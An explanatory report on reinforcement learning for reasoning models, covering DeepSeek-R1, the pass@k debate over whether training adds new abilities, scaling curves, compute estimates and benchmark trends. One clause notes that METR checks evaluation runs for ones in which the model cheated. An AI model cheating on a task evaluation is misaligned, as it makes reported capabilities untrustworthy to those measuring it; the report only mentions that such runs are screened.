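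DeepSeek also tested R1 on the 2025 AIME, whose problems appeared after R1 was trained. It solved 75%, compared with 80% for o1, so memorized problems cannot explain most of its ability. R1 improved much less on software engineering. It solved 49.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, compared with 42.0% for V3, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. DeepSeek said in January 2025 that it had not extensively applied large-scale reinforcement learning to software engineering because checking the work takes so long.

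### Teaching smaller models by imitation

DeepSeek used the roughly 800,000 examples from the third stage to train six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. The models learned to predict the text of the examples, with no reinforcement learning. Training one model on another's output is called distillation. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o.

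To compare learning by imitation with learning by trial and error, DeepSeek also ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B, the base model for one of its distilled models.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

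A model of this size can evidently reason much better than it learned to through its own attempts, so the 47% was a limit of that training run. When reinforcement learning levels off, a model may still have plenty of room to improve.

Distillation also helps explain why the method spread so fast in 2025. A developer with access to a strong reasoning model's output could skip most of the search. But this only helps developers who are behind, and DeepSeek thought that surpassing the best existing models might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

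### Measuring what a model can do in many attempts

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a problem is correct. If a model has written *n* answers to a problem and *c* of them are right, the standard estimate is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Suppose 2 of 10 answers are right. Pass@1 is 1 − 8/10 = 20%. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to choose five answers, and 56 of them contain only wrong ones, so the result is 1 − 56/252 = 78%.

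A model can score higher than another at pass@1 but lower at large *k*. For example, on a ten-problem test, the base model might have a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while the trained model has a 90% chance on seven of them and no chance on the other three.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 10 | 40% | 70% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 70% |

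The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model has wider coverage, meaning it can solve more of the problems at least occasionally. The base model overtakes the trained model at about 24 attempts.

*DeepSeekMath* reported a milder version of this pattern in February 2024. Reinforcement learning improved a 7-billion-parameter model's majority-vote accuracy but not its pass@k. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that training seemed to make the model more likely to give right answers it could already produce, without improving its fundamental capabilities.

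### The case that training adds no new ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea much more widely in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared how models did on mathematics, programming and image-based problems before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 1,024 answers per problem. The starting models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. Those used for mathematics were base models, while those used for programming and images had already had some post-training.

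The trained models scored higher when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

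With so many attempts, some right answers in mathematics will be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 such problems from GSM8K, the base model had produced at least one valid chain of thought. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass every test.

One of the base model's AIME solutions shows that self-correction can exist before any reinforcement learning. The problem is to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. When its first attempt gave a negative number, the model wrote that this was impossible and started again. It then reached a contradiction, tried a third approach and got the correct answer, 73. Training makes such solutions common, but the researchers picked this one from 2,048 samples.

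They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and measured it along the way. These are the results on 821 similar problems that they had held back:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

One-attempt accuracy (pass@1) nearly tripled while coverage shrank. Coverage fell by less than 1 point in the first 150 steps and by more than 4 points between steps 150 and 450. Over those later steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the held-out ones, so by then the model was mostly learning the particular problems in its training set. Some of the loss of coverage may therefore come from training too long on too few problems.

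*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) gives another reason for the narrowing. Learning to solve some problems can make a model worse at others, and training favors problems that the base model already solves often. GRPO favors these problems because the model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. In groups of 16, all the answers are wrong 85% of the time if the model has a 1% chance of solving the problem, and 98% of the time if the chance is 0.1%.

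Even if Yue and colleagues are right, training has room to improve. After 450 steps, their model's pass@1 was still about 41 points below the base model's pass@256, and the gap stayed above 40 points with each of the six reinforcement learning algorithms they tried. Lucky guesses inflate the gap somewhat, but the trained model was still unreliable on most of the problems the base model could occasionally solve. Better pretraining could also raise the limit set by the base model. On this view, the method would stall only if the gap between trained and base models had closed and base models had stopped improving.

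Reliability can also amount to a new ability in practice. Suppose a task has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time. At 30% per step, it would need tens of billions of attempts to expect a single success. In a test of single steps, an improvement from 30% to 99% would count only as better sampling of a known skill, but it would turn the whole task from practically impossible into one the model usually completes. Yue and colleagues mostly used short, self-contained problems, where this effect is small.

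### Evidence that training can go further

Other researchers have found cases where reinforcement learning enabled a model to solve problems it could not solve before. One of the first replies was ProRL, a method that trains models for an unusually long time. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that ProRL extended what a model could solve on tasks where the base model did poorly, notably puzzles with letter shapes. But the training data in such work is often large and mixed, so it is hard to tell how the model found the new solutions.

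*RL Grokking Recipe* therefore used a narrower test, a single family of puzzles with 742 examples for training and 100 for testing. The starting model, with 4 billion parameters, did not fully solve any of them in 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning in several stages, it solved them all. This is hard to explain if training only made the model repeat correct answers it already gave occasionally. The result shows that reinforcement learning can exceed the supposed limit, but a test on one kind of artificial puzzle can't show how often that happens in ordinary training.

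*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two sets of results by arguing that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has two phases. Training first reinforces tokens that were already likely, which narrows coverage. Once their probabilities settle, further training can shift toward promising tokens that were initially unlikely, and coverage can grow. If so, Yue and colleagues may have stopped during the first phase. Coverage in their run was still falling at step 450, and they left open whether much more training would change the result.

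The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that this family of algorithms makes no progress if the base model cannot produce any correct answer. The proof has limited practical importance, because a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however tiny. In practice, progress depends on whether a correct answer turns up often enough for training to find it. The number of attempts, the order of the problems and any help the model receives all affect this.

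### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested what a little help can do. They used five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and repeated the following procedure three times:

1. They sampled 256 answers to each problem to find out how hard it was for that particular model.
2. They picked 10 problems that the model solved only rarely and 10 that lay just beyond its reach, and trained it on a stronger model's solutions to them.
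3. They ran ordinary GRPO on a range of problems suited to the model's current level.

Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across the five models and three mathematics tests. The new procedure raised it by an average of 9.8 points and also improved pass@1 for every model.

The first number supports Yue and colleagues, although coverage stayed nearly flat and did not clearly shrink. The second suggests that reinforcement learning is limited partly because the model has trouble getting started on hard problems. A few worked solutions bring some of these problems within reach, and reinforcement learning can then make further progress. Zelikman and colleagues used hints for the same purpose in 2022.

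A leading developer has no stronger model to get solutions from. It could pay human experts, give its own model hints, or order problems from easier to harder, but Cai and colleagues tested none of these in isolation. At least three of their five starting models had also been through post-training, so the experiment is weaker evidence about true base models.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes the current consensus as a middle position, in which reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on problems the base model can already solve and may produce new abilities near the edge of what it can do. This view fits most of the experiments, including the unchanged coverage after ordinary training and the puzzles that went from no solutions to a perfect score. It does not settle how much of the improvement in leading models comes from each effect.

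Scale is the main obstacle to settling it. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025), which used a single 7-billion-parameter model, warns that its own conclusions may not hold for other tasks, model families or sizes. The same caution applies to most of this research. The run in which Yue and colleagues tracked coverage was tiny next to R1-Zero, and R1-Zero itself is now almost two years old:

| | Yue and colleagues | R1-Zero |
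|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 671 billion (37 billion used per token) |
| Training steps | 450 | 10,400 |
| Answers per question | 8 | 16 |
| Longest answer allowed, in tokens | 8,192 | 32,768, later 65,536 |
| Answers generated in total | about 0.5 million | about 5.3 million |
| Passes through the training questions | about 29 | 1.6 |

The small experiments are still relevant despite the difference in scale. Yue and colleagues also tested DAPO-32B, a stronger model trained by other researchers, and its base model eventually overtook it too. But the small runs cannot show what happens when a developer trains a much larger model on millions of answers and a wide range of problems, with few repetitions. Outsiders cannot compare the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini with their base models, because the developers do not release the base models.

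## Scaling experiments: what more training and longer thinking buy

The experiments on base models don't show how much a developer gains by using more compute. OpenAI published the first evidence on the day it released o1-preview, in two charts that plot o1's AIME accuracy against training compute and test-time compute. Since then, researchers have mostly studied how far accuracy keeps rising with compute and how long developers can afford to keep adding more.

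### o1's two curves

Both charts have a logarithmic horizontal axis, so each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. The points lie close to a straight line:

accuracy = *a* + *b* · log₁₀(*C*)

*C* is compute, and *b* is the number of percentage points gained from a tenfold increase. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes in September 2024 but later published a version with relative values. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford measured the slopes of these charts and of a training chart that OpenAI showed when it launched o3.

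| What OpenAI increased | Increase in compute | AIME accuracy | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time compute, o1 | 100× | about 20% to 80% | 30 points |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 | 100× | about 33% to 66% | 16 points |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 and then o3 | 10,000× | about 26% to 88% | 16 points |

On a line like this, equal gains cost ten times more each time. Suppose one unit of training brings a model to 33%, and each tenfold increase adds 16 points:

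| Training compute | Accuracy | Extra compute for the last 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | |
| 10 | 49% | 9 |
| 100 | 65% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 81% | 900 |

Progress can still be steady over time. If the developer increases compute tenfold every year, the model gains 16 points every year. The yearly gain shrinks if compute grows more slowly or if the line flattens. The line has to flatten eventually, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and Ord presumes that the straight part is the middle of an S-shaped curve. On the o3 chart, it had not visibly flattened after a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

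Extra attempts at test time can also improve results a lot. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and tested it on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile of contestants. With 10,000 submissions per problem, and the contest's graders picking out the best attempt, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

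### How much compute reasoning training uses

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that chips perform. Few companies publish this number for reasoning training, so Epoch AI made estimates in May 2025. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, it multiplied 90 training steps by 64 problems per step, 8 answers per problem and about 10,000 tokens per answer, which gives about 460 million tokens. At 6 operations per token for each of the model's 14 billion parameters, the total is about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations.

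| Model | Compute for reinforcement learning | Compared with pretraining its base model |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 10²⁰ operations | under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 10²³ | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10²³ | about 20% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 10 times o1's | unknown |

The o3 figure comes from the launch chart. OpenAI's presenters did not say what kind of compute it showed, but Epoch thinks it must be reasoning training. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had 10,000 times less compute than o3 and already scored about 25% on the AIME, which would be very unlikely if the chart showed total training compute.

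The estimate for R1 is probably too high. Epoch made it before DeepSeek published R1's training details in Nature, and assumed that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens. R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers would total only about 0.2 trillion tokens even if every one had reached the length limit, so R1's own rounds of reinforcement learning would have to be more than eight times as large as R1-Zero's to make up the difference. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), or 3.75% of its pretraining compute.

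Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron Ultra are a poor guide to the leading models because, before reinforcement learning, both were trained on reasoning written by other companies' models (o3-mini for Phi-4-reasoning and R1 for Llama-Nemotron Ultra). Llama-Nemotron Ultra still scored about as well as o1 on benchmarks, so you can't tell from a good score how much a developer spent on reinforcement learning.

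### Epoch's forecast of a slowdown

Epoch used these estimates to argue that the fast early growth could not last. The argument has four steps:

1. o3 came out four months after o1 with ten times as much reasoning training.
2. Reasoning training was still small next to the largest training runs, which used more than 10²⁶ operations in total, but probably by a factor of less than 1,000.
3. The compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year.
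4. Reasoning training is part of a model's total training. If it kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the scale of the largest runs, perhaps within a year, and after that it could grow only as fast as they did.

The date depends on the starting gap. Let *F* be the compute of the largest runs and *R* that of reasoning training. Tenfold growth every four months is three powers of ten a year, and fourfold growth is 0.6 of a power of ten, so the number of years until they meet is

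*t* = log₁₀(*F* ÷ *R*) ÷ (3 − 0.6)

With *F* at 10²⁶ and *R* at 6 × 10²³, *t* is about 0.9 years. If the R1 estimate is ten times too high, the meeting point comes only five months later.

At 16 points per tenfold increase in compute, a thousandfold increase each year would add 48 points a year, while a fourfold increase would add about 10. The yearly gain from more compute would therefore fall by four-fifths, a severe slowdown but not a stall. Epoch wrote only that progress "may slow down", because better data and algorithms might have contributed more to the early gains than compute had. It also thought o3 was very likely not at the ceiling.

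### How the forecast turned out

In July 2025, two months after the forecast, xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 included a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining. Ord thought in November that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that level but were probably close.

The evidence for 2026 is patchier. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), the coding company Cursor disclosed that it had spent more compute on reinforcement learning for its model Composer 1.5 than on pretraining the base model. The article, by a marketing agency, concludes that the same is now true at the leading laboratories, but Cursor's disclosure cannot establish that. Kantrowitz's *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (2026) reported that by February, Scale AI, which supplies training data to Google DeepMind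 and Meta, was working mostly on reinforcement learning. In November, Lambert's *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) compared the resources that frontier post-training now requires with those of pretraining in early 2023.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released during the year, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) adds that Anthropic confirmed that this total includes reinforcement learning. A reply on the same page points out that the company's largest models may still have used more.

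If the compute used for reasoning training had grown tenfold every four months from Epoch's estimate for R1, it would have reached about 3 × 10²⁸ operations by now, more than 300 times the total training compute of most of this year's Claude models. So Epoch was right that the early pace would end. It is unclear whether it ended within a year at OpenAI or Google, because neither publishes how much of its training compute goes to reasoning.

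The slowdown in capability has not followed so far. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, observed that the best score on Epoch's capability index had risen at a roughly constant rate since reasoning models arrived in 2024. Something must have made up for the slower growth in compute, and there are several candidates:

- Better algorithms get more out of the same compute. Anthropic gives this as the reason its models need so little.
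- Pretraining has picked up again. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, writes that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove its gains for 18 months before it fixed its problems with pretraining. Radar Digital cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Measured capabilities have not sped up to match.
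- Companies scaled up at different times. nostalgebraist notes that Anthropic's own models sped up only in late 2025, about a year after OpenAI's, and suspects that large-scale reasoning training simply reached Anthropic later. The industry's best score could then keep rising steadily even if each company's burst of growth was short.

Nobody outside the companies can say how much each contributed, but Anthropic's figures show the same pattern as GPT-4o and o3, in which capability rose without better pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index. As Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it does not reflect what a model learns in that later stage.

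### Where the curve bends

OpenAI's charts cannot show where the line bends, because they stop too early. Khatri and colleagues, most of them working at Meta, looked for the bend in controlled experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems, tested it every 100 steps on 1,000 similar problems they had held back, and fitted this curve to the results:

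*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) ÷ (1 + (*C*mid ÷ *C*)^*B*)

*R* is the share of right answers after compute *C*, and *R*₀ is the share at the start. *A* is the ceiling that the model approaches with unlimited compute. *C*mid is the compute at which it has made half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply it climbs. Here is an invented example with *R*₀ = 20%, *A* = 60%, *C*mid = 10 and *B* = 1:

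| Compute | Right answers | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.6% | |
| 10 | 40.0% | 16.4 points |
| 100 | 56.4% | 16.4 points |
| 1,000 | 59.6% | 3.2 points |
| 10,000 | 60.0% | 0.4 points |

Anyone who had only the first three rows would see a straight line and might predict 73% for the fourth.

Khatri and colleagues then tested whether they could predict the bend in the curve. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, predicted the next 50,000, and continued training. The results followed the prediction closely. The same method also worked on a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, where it predicted the results from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours.

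Their other main finding is that the ceiling depends on how the developer trains the model:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% with the basic method |
| A different formula for limiting each update (CISPO in place of DAPO's) | Raised the ceiling by a large margin with the basic method |
| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower at first, then a higher ceiling |
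| More answers in each training step | Slower at first, then a higher ceiling |
| A larger model | A much higher ceiling. Scout passed the small model's best result with a sixth of its training compute |
| Generating new answers while the model is still learning from earlier ones | Much faster, with almost the same ceiling |
| Rescaling the rewards in different ways | Little effect |

The gains from individual training choices don't simply add up. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices in a recipe they call ScaleRL, which had an estimated ceiling of 61%. Undoing one choice at a time usually barely changed the ceiling and mainly slowed learning. They also found that some methods that led with little compute fell behind with more.

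A training run that levels off may have reached the limit of its particular recipe, model and set of problems. Khatri and colleagues increased compute by repeating the same problems, so the ceilings they found may partly reflect a lack of new problems. The formula also assumes that the model and data stay fixed, so a company that replaces both every few months moves to a new curve each time.

Two later papers give reasons to doubt that researchers can locate the ceiling in an ordinary run. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes that the S-curve flattens only after very long training, and uses a straight line on a logarithmic axis instead. It also finds that a model's pretraining loss predicts its performance after reinforcement learning, which supports DeepSeek's observation that better base models gain more. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that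 both kinds of curve fit the data almost perfectly. Both curves also predict mathematics results reliably up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but are less reliable on coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues tested their predictions over a similar range, at most about threefold. Forecasts that multiply compute by a thousand or a million have much weaker evidence behind them.

### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales poorly

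Ord accepts that reinforcement learning produced impressive gains. He argues that they were cheap only because companies started from almost nothing, and that the next gains of the same size will be unaffordable.

He begins with the slopes of OpenAI's charts, where a 100-fold increase in test-time compute raised o1's score from 20% to 80%. The slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so the same improvement takes twice as many powers of ten, or a 10,000-fold increase. Similarly, o3 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens per answer to match it.

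Ord links this to how little a model learns from each attempt. Pretraining provides a correction at every token, while reinforcement learning may give a single right-or-wrong mark for 10,000 tokens. That mark carries at most one bit of information, and only 0.08 bits on average if the model solves the problem 1% of the time. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

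However, the small amount of information learned per operation cannot explain the shallow slope by itself. If the model learned 10,000 times less from every operation, the curve would move to the right but keep its shape. For the slope to fall, learning has to become less efficient as training goes on, which could happen if answers get longer. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps.

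Each new model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Ord cites two earlier estimates that 100 times more training improves performance roughly as much as 1,000 times more test-time compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many powers of ten as test-time compute for the same gain, so by Ord's argument, a jump of that size would take about 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning.

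Such increases were possible while reinforcement learning was a rounding error in the budget. The table counts pretraining as 1:

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Growth in the total from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

Grok 4 was at the level shown in the third row. A further 1,000,000-fold increase from that level would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips in xAI's data center with five new data centers of the same size, and using five years of the world's electricity. In November 2025, Ord expected that 10 or 100 times more reinforcement learning could bring perhaps one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5. After that, companies would mainly have to let models think longer, which costs them money on every question.

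### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that longer thinking often seems cheaper than more reinforcement learning when it can solve the task at all. But Epoch doubts the 10,000-fold figure, which comes from a few points on one company's charts for one kind of test. OpenAI also had little reason to use compute efficiently when reinforcement learning was a tiny part of its costs. Epoch cites experiments by Khatri and colleagues in which ScaleRL had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though at a far smaller scale than o3. If a better recipe doubled the slope of OpenAI's training curve, Ord's 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold.

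Ord's exchange rate also assumes that a company can choose between more training and longer thinking. Epoch notes that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they could not do before with any amount of test-time compute, so no exchange rate exists for those tasks.

The other dispute concerns the cost of each answer. Epoch estimates that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost was about a third as much. At the fastest rate in Epoch's range, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small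 models trained to imitate larger ones do better on tests than in general use.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose comments Epoch cites, adds that even the initial price should be compared with what a person would charge for the same work. If a model uses $200 of compute on a job that takes an engineer two days, that is a high price for a chatbot but much less than the engineer would charge. This is a good reply to Ord for professional work, but not for everyday questions that nobody would pay a person to answer.

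Longer thinking may also improve results more than it could in 2025. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, reports that some models now keep improving when they use more compute on a task than they used on any single task in training. If so, a company can get better results from a finished model without first paying to train it at that length, though each longer answer still costs more.

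Ord's million-fold figure is too uncertain to plan by, since it multiplies two rough conversion rates and extends them far beyond the data. His argument about budgets is stronger because it doesn't depend on an exact slope. Once reinforcement learning takes up half of a company's training compute, the company cannot increase it another hundredfold without greatly increasing its total training compute. The Claude figures fit that view, since compute stayed modest in most of the year's models. But those models kept improving anyway, so the budget limit doesn't mean that progress must stop.

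### The supply of problems and the cost of research

Training problems may run short before money for chips does. Since a model learns nothing from problems it always gets right, it uses up its training problems as it improves. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any problem once the model solved it 90% of the time, which improved the results. In its May 2025 forecast, Epoch warned that developers might not be able to find, write or generate enough varied problems to keep scaling. It also said it was unclear how far training on mathematics and code would help with less clear-cut work. Scale AI's shift toward reinforcement learning suggests that companies are paying for more problems, but it doesn't show how long they can keep expanding the supply.

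Developers also spend heavily on experiments before the final run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* covers OpenAI and two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research costs as they prepared to go public. At all three, final runs took less than half of the research compute. Reinforcement learning also uses chips inefficiently, because the model spends much of the time writing answers. Epoch assumes that chips reach 5% to 20% of their theoretical speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% in pretraining. At the midpoints of these ranges, the same number of operations costs twice as much in reinforcement learning.

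## Benchmark trends: did progress speed up when reasoning models arrived?

The best AI models have improved roughly twice as fast since 2024 as they did before on the two most widely used long-run measures. These are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, and METR's time horizon. Both lean toward programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and reasoning training works best. People disagree about when the speed-up began and what caused it.

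### How the ECI works

No single benchmark covers the whole period well. A test hard enough for a 2026 model would have given GPT-4 a score near zero, and the best models now get nearly everything right on the tests that suited GPT-4. The ECI links different tests through the models that have taken several of them, using a method that examiners also use to compare people who sat different papers. Epoch AI gives the formula for a related index that covers only mathematics:

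*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

*P* is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, *θ* is the model's ability, and *b* is the question's difficulty. The number *a* sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values of *θ*, *b* and *a* that best match the recorded results. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

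Here is an invented example with *a* = 1:

| Model's ability | Score on an easy test (*b* = −1) | Score on a hard test (*b* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 5% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 2 | 95% | 27% |
| 3 | 98% | 50% |

Ability rises by the same amount in every row, but scores rise by 15, 7 and then 3 points on the easy test, and by 7, 15 and then 23 points on the hard test. Someone who had only the easy test might conclude that progress was stalling, while the hard test alone would make progress seem to be accelerating.

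Epoch then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, gets 150. These two numbers are a convention, so a model that scores 165 isn't 10% better than GPT-5. Equal gains on the scale represent equal improvements only under the formula's assumptions, so a gain from 160 to 170 may matter more or less in practice than one from 130 to 140.

### How METR measures time horizons

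METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them.

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. It gives the model suitable tools and runs it six times on each task, checking for runs in which the model cheated.
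3. It fits a curve to the model's success rate against the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form:

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *H*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *H* is the time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *H* is 4 hours and *k* is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

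A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes them several times faster. The model's chance of success also varies from task to task, rather than being 50% on every four-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

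METR timed people who were new to the task, so its human times are closer to a freelancer's than to an experienced employee's. Naam (2026) points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on companies' own work are far shorter.

### Epoch's test of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether a single straight line still described progress since 2023. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine learning code. It fitted eight curves to each, where *y* is capability and *t* is time:

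| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Two separate lines | One for reasoning models, one for the rest | Can jump and then change |
| Line with at most one bend | A computer decides whether and where | Can change once |
| Line with a logarithmic term | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises very slowly |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises steadily |
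| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Rises |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Rises by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b* ÷ (*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at date *t*₀ |

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of models from the next six months. Then it added one more data point, fitted the curves again, and repeated the process until it reached the end of the data. It scored the predictions with the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses. For example, a curve that missed by 1, 2 and 3 points would have an error of √((1 + 4 + 9) ÷ 3), or about 2.2.

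Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, partly because a company that releases models more often can appear to progress faster. The overall result was the same each time. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, and separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models jumped once and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

Several of the other accelerating curves fit the data almost as well, so Epoch could not determine the exact growth rate. Two separate lines imply steady progress from now on, while a hyperbola implies progress that accelerates without limit. None of the eight curves levels off, so the study did not test whether progress was approaching a ceiling.

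WeirdML V2 was the exception, because a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch says this may be because developers have not focused their training on the kind of work WeirdML tests, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch also notes that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect.

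If the first reason is right, the speed-up may be limited to skills that developers have trained for. Epoch warns that the three measures showing faster progress concentrate on programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Because all three favor the same kind of task, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### The numbers behind the two lines

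In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted the two lines again, using 13 record-setting reasoning models and 10 record-setting models of the older kind. Reasoning models gained about 14 points a year, compared with about 6 for the others. If *t* is the number of years since 12 September 2024, the lines are approximately

reasoning models: *y* = 137.3 + 14.2*t*

other models: *y* = 132.6 + 6.4*t*

| Date | Reasoning line | Other line | Gap |
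|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | 137.3 | 132.6 | 4.7 |
| 12 September 2025 | 151.5 | 139.0 | 12.5 |
| 12 September 2026 | 165.6 | 145.4 | 20.2 |
| 3 December 2026 | 168.8 | 146.8 | 22.0 |

The initial jump of 4.7 points equaled about nine months of progress at the old rate. It accounts for only a fifth of the gap in December 2026, and the faster rate accounts for the rest. But the second line is hypothetical after February 2025, when Epoch's record of non-reasoning models ends. Nobody knows how fast these models would have improved if companies had kept working on them.

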